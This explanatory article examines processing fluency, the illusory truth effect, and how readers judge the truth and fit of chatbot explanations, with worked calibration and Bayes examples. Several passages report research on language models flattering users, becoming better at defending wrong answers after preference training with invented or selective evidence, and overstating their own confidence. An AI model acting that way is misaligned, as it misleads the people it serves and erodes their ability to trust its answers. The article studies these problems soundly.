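# Processing fluency and the illusion of understanding in conversations with language models

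## Three judgments a reader makes about a chatbot's explanation

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to read, recall or follow something. People often take that ease as a sign that a statement is true or that they have understood it, and they can be wrong about either. Chatbots such as ChatGPT make this problem more pressing because they produce readable explanations of almost anything within seconds, correct or not, and adapt them to the user's life on request. Psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers now study when such explanations actually inform people rather than just making them feel informed.

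In the autumn of 2024, a prompt became popular online that asked ChatGPT to draw on all of a user's past conversations and name one thing the user might not know about themselves. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described the reply he got in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*. It credited him with a "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity" and a natural ability to make robust and resourceful tools, and offered some of his projects as evidence. ChatGPT keeps short notes about a user and adds them to the start of each new conversation. Willison checked his and found only a few, to the effect that he programs in Python on a Mac, speaks and consults, and runs some open-source projects. The supposed insight was mostly a compliment based on those notes. Others found such replies persuasive, and some of them objected on Twitter when he compared the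 replies to horoscopes.

A user who finds a chatbot's explanation convincing has made three separate judgments, usually without noticing. The first is that the explanation is true. Processing fluency affects this judgment most directly, since people tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easy to read or when they have encountered it before. The second is that they understand the explanation. Here they can be misled by the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they can explain how something works. The third is that the explanation fits their case. This judgment can be distorted by the Barnum effect, in which people accept a vague description that fits almost anyone as an accurate account of themselves.

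A reader can get one of these judgments right and another wrong. Willison's reply may well be true of him, and it is not hard to understand, but it doesn't distinguish him from thousands of other programmers, so only the third judgment goes wrong. A reader can also understand a false theory, or rightly believe a chatbot's account of why bread rises and still have no idea what halving the yeast would do.

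The theory doesn't have to be about the user, either. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), the conversation moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework. Few people in his position could check such a claim directly, so they have to judge it mostly by how sensible it sounds and how well they seem to follow it. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes the general error of taking linguistic plausibility as a substitute for truth.

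### What a language model is, and what preference training rewards

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on huge collections of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. This first stage of training is therefore close to training for fluent prose, but it favors true statements only insofar as they are also likely continuations. Türkoğlu (2026) notes in *Large Language Models* that a model that predicts text well is not automatically helpful or truthful.

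Preference training is a large part of the second stage, which turns this text generator into an assistant. In the standard version, people compare answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) explains that some developers replace the human raters with another AI system.

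The reward model commonly rests on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The formula has no term for truth, which affects the score only as far as raters notice and prefer it.

They do notice it to some extent. Türkoğlu describes OpenAI's early test of preference training, in which raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. When answering from a supplied text, the preference-trained model also added unsupported information less often (21% against 41%). Preference training therefore does more than teach models to sound good.

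Raters also reward surface features that they were not asked about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people, who had first said how much various qualities mattered to them. On average, they rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based proxies for the qualities it did mention. These proxies are crude, so a weak correlation with the one for factuality does not mean that people ignored the facts. Stated priorities matched the ratings better when Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' impressions of each model.

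Training can then enlarge a small bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers also wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as vagueness, jargon or sycophancy (agreeing with or praising the user regardless of the merits). Language models acting as judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time. A developer who replaces human raters with automated ones may therefore get a model that flatters users more than they want.

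*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that approval of a model's answers can rise without a matching rise in correctness. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference training. Participants had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, which they could consult. After preference training on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, participants accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model had become better at defending its mistakes, sometimes with invented or selective evidence.

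That model was small and is now several years old, and three minutes is a short time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Since then, developers have also relied heavily on rewards that check an answer against a known solution, which pushes models towards correct answers in mathematics and programming. A theory of someone's personality, or of why their team keeps missing deadlines, has no known solution to check it against, so training for such explanations still depends in large part on approval.

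Approval is also a poor guide to what helps a reader. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compares rhetorical styles for AI advice. The style participants liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy, and the style that improved it most ranked only in the middle of their preferences. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), Steyvers and Peters suggest that people tend to give lower ratings to answers that express uncertainty, so training on their preferences may discourage models from expressing it.

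### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers compare confidence with accuracy to find out whether a persuasive answer has misled anyone. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers, six of them right, and after each one a reader states how likely it is to be right. If her confidence averages 80%, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points, because only 60% of the answers were right. Calibration is the match between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, so she would have been well calibrated if her confidence had averaged 60%.

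A reader can reach that average by rating his confidence at 60% for each of the ten answers. His calibration is then perfect, but his ratings don't help him decide which answers to act on. They lack discrimination, the extent to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means that every right answer got more confidence than every wrong one. With six right answers and four wrong ones there are 24 pairs to compare, and a tie counts as half. Here are four imaginary readers of the same ten answers:

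| Reader | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Average | Overconfidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all | 80% on all | 80% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| B | 60% on all | 60% on all | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 70% on four, 45% on two | 70% on two, 45% on two | 60% | 0 | 0.58 |
| D | 100% on all | 99% on all | 99.6% | 39.6 points | 1 |

Reader C rates the right answer higher in 8 of the 24 pairs, the wrong answer higher in 4, and both the same in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (8 + 6) / 24, or about 0.58. Reader D is adapted from an example in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). D is very overconfident, but anyone who knew D's habits could sort the ten answers into right and wrong without a mistake.

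An overall average can hide errors that cancel out, so many researchers use a stricter measure, the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy within each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. By this measure, Reader C has an error of 4 points. Reader B still has an error of zero, so even the stricter measure cannot replace the AUC.

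Real readers are much like C in discrimination but lack C's calibration. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Across three models, the readers' AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own confidence, computed from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, reached between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same kind of question. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that the written explanations mostly didn't convey. The models are old, and most of the readers had no expertise in the subjects, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems or to specialists. But people who ask a chatbot to explain something are often novices too.

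*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' own AUCs on factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. A reader with an AUC of 0.59 would presumably have to discard more correct answers to reach the same error rate.

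### Confidence in what?

Experiments on chatbots and overconfidence do not all measure the same confidence, and a finding about one kind need not hold for another.

Steyvers and colleagues asked about confidence in the model's answer, which corresponds to the judgment "this is true". Confidence in one's own understanding is a separate judgment. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at visualizations of how an AI system reached its decisions, with and without a language model's explanation. The explanations raised people's ratings of their understanding of the system and their trust in it, and those whose felt understanding rose more tended to gain more trust. None of these ratings measures tested understanding, which is how well people do when they must explain, predict or apply what they have read. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Chromik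 and colleagues that did test understanding. People who had seen a system's explanations felt that they understood its behaviour, but they predicted its decisions in new cases poorly.

The third judgment is confidence in one's own performance, which matters whenever people use a chatbot to get something done. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), participants worked on ten logic problems from a law-school admission test with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only the model's answers solved 6.2 problems on average but believed they had solved 7.9. Their AUC, which here concerns confidence in their own responses, was 0.59. The model alone would have scored 5, so these participants were right to think they had added something, even though they overestimated their scores. Overestimating one's own score doesn't necessarily mean trusting the model too much, since a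 participant might think the model mediocre and credit herself with catching all its mistakes.

The judgment "it fits my case" matches none of these three. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how accurately a description portrays them. People can give a high rating, and even be right, when the description would suit anyone.

One experiment shows why it is useful to ask about the kinds of confidence separately. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and to rate their confidence in themselves and in the AI system before and after each plan. In their second study, they gave advice to a random subset of the 300 participants. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had deliberately deleted one key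 planning step from each AI-written text. Participants who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check it thoroughly and missed key information.

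## Why text that is easy to process seems true

The processing fluency that makes a statement seem true can come from many sources. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list the contrast between print and background, the readability of fonts and handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. Simple wording, rhyme and repetition can also make a sentence easier to process. A text is also easier to follow when its parts fit together and fit what the reader already knows.

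Only some of the things that make a text easy or hard to process bear on whether it is true. Contradictions and pale grey print both make a text harder to follow, but only the contradictions are a reason to doubt it. Readers notice the ease without necessarily noticing where it comes from, so they may find an argument more convincing partly because of a clear font or a second reading.

### Repetition

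Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) reported the classic experiment in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, college students read 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and rated on a seven-point scale how sure they were that each was true. Few students would have known whether the statements were true. One said that basketball became an Olympic sport in 1925 (it was 1936). Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions, and the other forty were new each time. Average ratings of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed flat. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

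Psychologists call this rise the illusory truth effect. The effect was modest here. Four is the middle of a seven-point scale, so the students went from almost no opinion to leaning slightly towards "true".

Researchers measure the effect in two ways. They compare people's first and second ratings of the same statement, or they compare ratings of repeated and new statements in the same session. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations by the first method and about 0.5 by the second. One possible reason for the gap is that new statements seem less true when they appear beside familiar ones, which only the second method would detect. The first method also requires people to judge each statement's truth when they first see it, and later work suggests that doing so weakens the effect.

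*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. After a correction for this, repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings followed bell curves, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

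The average conceals large differences between studies. These are some of the estimates by Ye and colleagues for different kinds of study:

| Kind of study | Illusory truth effect (standard deviations) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| People only read the statements the first time | 0.47 | 73 |
| People did an unrelated task with them, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
| People judged their truth the first time | 0.10 | 78 |
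| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Repetition word for word | 0.36 | 350 |
| Repetition of the meaning in other words | 0.63 | 16 |
| No sign of whether the statement was true | 0.43 | 287 |
| Some sign that it was false | −0.18 | 40 |

The effect nearly disappeared when people had to decide whether a statement was true as soon as they first read it, perhaps because this made them search their memory for relevant facts. Some of the individual studies suggest that this protection wears off after about two days. General warnings that some statements would be false made no detectable difference, whether they came before the first reading or before the final judgment.

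Specific signs of falsehood worked better and on average even reversed the effect, so people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. Telling people at the end of the first session which statements were false seemed especially effective, while attaching a label such as "disputed" seemed to do almost nothing. But there were only seven estimates for telling people and five for labels, and the studies also differed in other ways.

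Repeating a statement in different words also makes it seem truer. The estimated effect is larger than for exact repetition, but it rests on so little data that the difference could easily be chance. Users might therefore find their own ideas more believable after a chatbot rephrases them.

The effect was also about as large for false statements as for true ones. Repetition therefore raises people's average confidence but does not much change how well they tell true statements from false ones.

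### Legibility, wording and rhyme

Repetition doesn't test fluency alone, because someone who remembers seeing a statement before may reasonably take the agreement of two sources as a sign that it is right. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the printed statements to separate ease from memory.

Reber and Schwarz showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often than chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely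 to make it seem truer.

Print colours are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The effect of print colour was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third the size of the repetition effect. The difference doesn't show that ease of seeing matters less than ease of understanding, because nobody had checked whether the colours and the repetitions changed felt ease by the same amount. Reviewers make this point in the *Peer Review File* (2026) published with the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues.

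More worryingly, the colour effect may not be reliable. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe & Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that followed up an earlier finding that a statement seems especially true when it is suddenly easy to read after a run of difficult ones. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did affect how easy they were to read. But neither the contrast nor a sudden switch in contrast affected how true the statements seemed. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of earlier studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

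Research on wording has had similar problems. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that people judge concrete statements to be truer than abstract ones about the same thing. "A punches B" is more concrete than "A hurts B", which doesn't specify what A did. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson et al., 2019) repeated the experiment, following a plan published in advance, and found much smaller effects.

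People rated the rhyming saying "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as more accurate than the same saying with "unmasks" as its last word. The rhyme may have made the saying easier to process. People may also take beauty as a sign of truth, or the rhyming version might sound more like a time-tested proverb.

The evidence that repetition makes statements seem truer is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a pleasant appearance does. Nearly all of it also concerns single sentences on topics people know little about. A page of explanation gives readers more to judge by, such as whether each step follows from the last, but it isn't clear whether this makes them rely less on fluency or just gives fluency more chances to mislead them.

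### People who know better

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who could give the correct answer when asked. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition would sway only people who didn't know the answer. Half of the statements in the study concerned facts that participants could be expected to know. One false statement, for example, was that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots.

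Fazio and colleagues explained this with a model in which people call a statement true without consulting their memory if it feels easy enough to process. Otherwise, they search their memory, and if they find nothing, they guess. In the rival model, people search their memory first and rely on fluency only when the search fails.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two models are. Let K be the chance that people retrieve the relevant knowledge, F the chance that fluency settles the matter, and G the chance that a guess is "true". The chance that someone calls a false statement true is then

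fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose that people know the relevant fact well (K = 0.9), that they guess "true" half the time, and that repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.2. If people rely on fluency first, the share who call the false statement true rises from 14.5% to 24%. If they rely on knowledge first, it rises only from 5.5% to 6%. The best test of which comes first is therefore a statement that almost everyone knows to be false.

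*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports such a test. The researchers first reanalysed seven older datasets, including those of Fazio and colleagues, with improved versions of both models. Among other changes, they allowed that people might find it easier to confirm a true statement from memory than to refute a false one. The two models then did about equally well, so the reanalysis did not show which was better.

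In a new experiment, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged 120 statements, including the first 60, as true or false. Some of the false statements were plausible and others were absurd. Repetition made statements seem truer, with an effect of 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 for absurd ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

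In the second experiment, 126 students read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one before each statement. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, a student might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made students much more accurate but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but this time it didn't fit well either.

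Knowledge therefore seems to protect people from the illusory truth effect more than Fazio and colleagues believed, but not completely. Even "Elephants run faster than cheetahs" appears to gain some credibility when people see it five times and rate its truth on a 100-point scale. Ye and colleagues report that the effect also occurs at all levels of cognitive ability and persists when researchers pay people to be accurate.

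### Why ease might pass for truth

The most common explanation is that people misjudge why a statement is easy to process. For example, a reader finds a statement easy because she saw it last week, but she doesn't realize this and takes the ease as a sign that the statement is true. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink when people realize where the ease comes from.

This doesn't explain why ease should suggest truth in particular. One answer is that people have learned the connection from experience, because the true things they come across are usually easier to process than the false ones. If so, they should also be able to unlearn it. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this, in which the illusory truth effect reversed when participants learned to associate fluency with falsehood.

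A newer explanation, the referential theory, gives less importance to the feeling of ease. In this theory, people judge a statement by whether the ideas in it have counterparts in memory and whether those counterparts fit together. Reading "Osorno is in Chile" links Osorno to Chile in memory, and reading it again strengthens the link, so the statement fits better with the reader's memory. This would explain why a second statement that mentions the same things but relates them in a way that conflicts with the first doesn't produce the effect. It would also explain why the effect is weak for absurd statements, which conflict with too much of what people already know.

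The explanations are compatible, and most of the evidence fits more than one of them. Print colour is the exception because it changes how easily people read a statement without adding any links in memory. If the colour effect were reliable, the referential theory could not be a complete explanation. Aktepe and Heck did not find the effect, which removes some of the best evidence that ease matters apart from memory, but the reversal experiment still suggests that people learn how to interpret ease.

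### When ease is good evidence

All this can make reliance on fluency look like a defect. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that it is reasonable in a world where most of the statements people meet are true and the true ones are easier to process. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument precise. Let p be the share of statements that are true, a the chance that a true statement is fluent, and b the chance that a false one is. Then

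P(true | fluent) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose that a statement is true with probability p = 0.7, and that it is fluent with probability a = 0.8 if it is true and b = 0.4 if it is false. Out of 100 statements, 70 would be true, and 56 of those would be fluent. The other 30 would be false, and 12 of those would be fluent. So 56 of the 68 fluent statements would be true (82%), compared with 14 of the 32 that are hard to process (44%). A reader with no other information would be right to trust the fluent statements more.

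But the gain is smaller than it looks from these percentages. If the reader believes every fluent statement and rejects every other one, she judges 74 statements correctly, 56 of them true and 18 false. If she simply believed everything, she would be right about 70. Fluency is more useful to someone who has to choose which statements to check first. Its AUC for telling true statements from false ones is 0.7 here, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

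The result also depends heavily on the numbers that go in:

| Situation | p | a | b | P(true given fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most statements are true, and true ones are more often fluent | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 82% |
| True and false statements are equally fluent | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Most statements are false, but true ones are more often fluent | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Most statements are true, but false ones are more often fluent | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 54% |

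The odds that a fluent statement is true are p/(1 − p) multiplied by a/b. The share of true statements, p, sets the starting odds, and a/b determines how much fluency should change the reader's estimate. When a and b are equal, fluency should not change it at all. A fluent statement may still be more likely true than false, but no more so than any other statement from the same source.

There are reasons to think that a really is larger than b in everyday life. People who independently check the same fact tend to agree on the true answer, while their mistakes differ, so the truth gets repeated more often. True statements also have to be consistent with one another, which should make them easier to fit into what a reader knows. In experiments, people judge statements they know to be true as easier to read than ones they know to be false. This finding only partly supports the argument, because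 knowing that a statement is true may be what makes it easy to read, and readers most need fluency as a cue when they don't know whether a statement is true.

The reviewers in the *Peer Review File* similarly object to the idea that people who infer truth from fluency are always making a mistake. Ease tends to accompany coherence, social consensus and agreement with what one knows. But people are insensitive to its source, and treat the ease that comes from a clear font as if it came from one of these.

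The laboratory results show that relying on fluency can mislead people, but not that it misleads them on balance. An experimenter who picks statements to repeat at random makes true and false ones equally easy to process on average, so a equals b by design, and anyone who keeps relying on fluency will make errors. Outside the laboratory, fluency becomes an unreliable guide when someone makes true and false statements equally easy to read. A skilled copywriter can do this, and a language model may too, if its fluent answers are no more likely to be right than its less fluent ones.

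### Does difficult text make people think harder?

If people are more likely to believe text because it is easy to read, they might be more careful when it is difficult. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* by Song and Schwarz (2008) provides some support for this. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know that Noah built it. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. In two experiments, Song and Schwarz printed such questions in either an easy or a difficult font, and people who read the difficult font were more likely to notice the error.

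People who read the questions in a difficult font also did worse on ordinary questions with no trick in them. Song and Schwarz explain both results by arguing that a difficult font makes people less willing to go with the first answer that comes to mind. That helps only when the first answer is wrong. Someone asked how many animals of each kind Noah took on the ark is correct if she says "two" without thinking, but may not be if she starts to doubt herself.

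Whether a difficult font helps overall depends on how common misleading questions are. If one question in ten is misleading, the font increases the total number of correct answers only if it raises accuracy on misleading questions by more than nine times the amount it lowers accuracy on ordinary ones. A reader who expects most of a text to be sound would therefore need a very large improvement on the misleading parts to make up for the added mistakes on the rest.

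The best-known evidence that hard-to-read text improves reasoning comes from a 2007 study by Adam Alter and colleagues. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The right answer is 5 cents. Of the students who read the problems in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small grey font that was hard to make out.

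That striking result came from a small sample. In 2015, Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found that people took slightly longer over problems in the difficult font but didn't solve more of them. They also compared people of different cognitive ability and tests in different settings, and found no circumstances in which the font helped. This doesn't directly overturn Song and Schwarz's result, since noticing a wrong name in a question is a different task from solving a maths problem. But it leaves little reason to expect that making an explanation harder to read will make people reason better about it.

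## Whether fluent, long and confident answers are more often right

Fluency helps people pick out true statements only when true statements are fluent more often than false ones. Language models may remove this difference. The argument runs as follows:

Premise 1: Readers take ease of processing as a sign that a text is true.

Premise 2: Ease is a useful sign only if false text tends to be harder to process than true text.

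Premise 3: Language models write false text as fluently as true text.

Conclusion: Ease is no guide to whether a model's text is true.

If right and wrong answers have the same chance a of being fluent, and p is the share of a model's answers that are right, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | fluent) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)a) = p

The *a* cancels out, so an answer's fluency doesn't help predict whether it is right. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, a reader who believes all of them will rarely go wrong, but fluency won't help her identify the 5% that are wrong.

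Fluency does harm when a reader keeps relying on it out of habit. Suppose she has learned from other sources that true statements are fluent twice as often as false ones, and therefore doubles the odds whenever a statement reads easily. She then starts using a chatbot whose answers are all fluent. Even if she knows how often the chatbot is right, she will be overconfident:

| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Her confidence in each answer | Overconfidence |
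|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 30% | 46% | 16 points |

Her AUC is 0.5 in every row, because she is equally confident in everything the chatbot writes.

How much a reader loses by switching to a chatbot depends on how reliably fluency signalled accuracy in her earlier sources. In conversation it may be quite reliable, since people often reveal their doubts. In Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer points out that a furrowed brow or a slow reply can show that a person is unsure, while a chatbot gives far fewer such cues. But polished human writing also hides most of these signs, so someone who gets most of her information from press releases may lose little by switching.

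### Can readers tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones?

The premise that most needs testing is that models write true and false text equally well. Steyvers and colleagues tested a broader question, whether people can use anything in a model's explanation to tell if its answer is right. They did not measure fluency itself.

Researchers recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each 40 questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions on which the models' own confidence ranged from low to high, so the models got only 50 to 63% of them right.

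For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's own confidence as the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they showed the model its answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models write by default. These readers had an AUC of about 0.6, well below that of the models' own confidence, and they were clearly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

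An AUC of 0.59 is only slightly better than guessing, so the premise is nearly true. Suppose readers sorted explanations into convincing and unconvincing ones. The AUC would then be 0.5 + (a − b)/2, where a and b are now the shares of right and wrong answers whose explanations are convincing. An AUC of 0.59 means that a exceeds b by 0.18, for example because 80% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones came with a convincing explanation. GPT-3.5 got 55% of these questions right. With those shares, a reader who found one of its explanations convincing should have raised her estimate that the answer was right only from 55% to 61%.

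Even this small gain may not come from the text, since readers could also use what they already knew about the subject, though they don't seem to have known much. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer, they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who rated themselves as relatively knowledgeable about a subject had an AUC of 0.60 for GPT-3.5's answers, compared with 0.58 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

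### Length and expressions of doubt

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer, and to explain it at length, briefly or not at all. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The versions without an explanation were a single sentence of about nine words. Another 179 people read a mixture of all nine combinations.

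One question was about a moving cart that collides with another and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. The confident version began "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and the doubtful one began "I am not completely sure", but both included the point that velocity is a vector quantity. Despite its opening, the doubtful version concluded that the carts would have the same velocity.

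These phrases strongly affected people's confidence in the answers. With every model, people were least confident in answers that began with "not sure", more confident in those that began with "somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began with "sure". Since the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of whether the answer was right, this shows that stated certainty itself changes how confident people are in an answer.

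Explanations of a hundred words also made people more confident in an answer than a nine-word sentence did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, and the statistical analysis favoured the view that length made no difference.

The researchers then asked what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They used a simple rule with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂, where c is the model's own confidence:

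- if c ≤ θ₁, the explanation states that the model is not sure;
- if θ₁ < c ≤ θ₂, it states that the model is somewhat sure;
- if c > θ₂, it states that the model is sure.

The researchers simulated a system that followed this rule by discarding every rating from the second experiment in which the wording did not match the model's confidence. No participant used such a system. The remaining ratings were better calibrated than those from people who had read the default explanations, and their AUC was higher for all three models.

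Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. After learning that the model was unsure, they still had to find a better answer, and most lacked the knowledge to do so. Outside an experiment, a reader could look the question up or ask an expert, so a warning might be more useful than this result suggests. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes another study in which confidence scores similarly improved the calibration of people's trust but not the accuracy of their decisions. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar.

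### Why a model's doubts don't show in its explanations

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why their models' explanations were more assertive than the models' own confidence justified. One is preference training, since raters tend to like long, detailed explanations. The other is that after a model chooses an answer, it adds the words most likely to follow, which are those that support the answer.

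Later research fits the idea that committing to an answer inflates confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were consistently more confident in answers attributed to them than in answers attributed to the user. For one group of wrong answers, the models correctly rated the probability of being right as close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user, but as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the confidence that models report.

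The method that Steyvers and colleagues simulated for matching wording to confidence used the model's internal probabilities. A developer who instead asks the model how sure it is may pass the model's overconfidence on to the user.

Failing at a task does not necessarily correct a chatbot's overconfidence. Bittel describes a study in which people and chatbots predicted how well they would do at several tasks and later estimated how well they had done. People were overconfident at first but lowered their estimates afterwards. Google's Gemini predicted that it would recognise about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, recognised fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had recognised more than 14. The models in this study are old, and Gemini was by far the worst of them at this task.

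In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. Without an explanation, their average confidence was 5.86 when the advice was right and 5.70 when it was wrong. Explanations made no overall difference. The system's certainty had a larger, though still modest, effect than its correctness.

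*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares four versions of an interface that presented a model's uncertainty differently, such as for individual words or for the whole answer. In every version, people were more confident in the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. None of the versions changed people's average confidence in the model or widened this gap.

People therefore still seem to have some ability to recognise a model's mistakes. These experiments measured average differences in confidence rather than AUC, so they don't show whether readers have improved since GPT-3.5.

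### Does preference training make mistakes more convincing?

If raters can't recognise a model's mistakes, training it to please them could make those mistakes harder to recognise. The main evidence for this comes from Wen and colleagues, whose participants judged a model's answers about a long story and accepted many more wrong ones after the model's preference training than before it.

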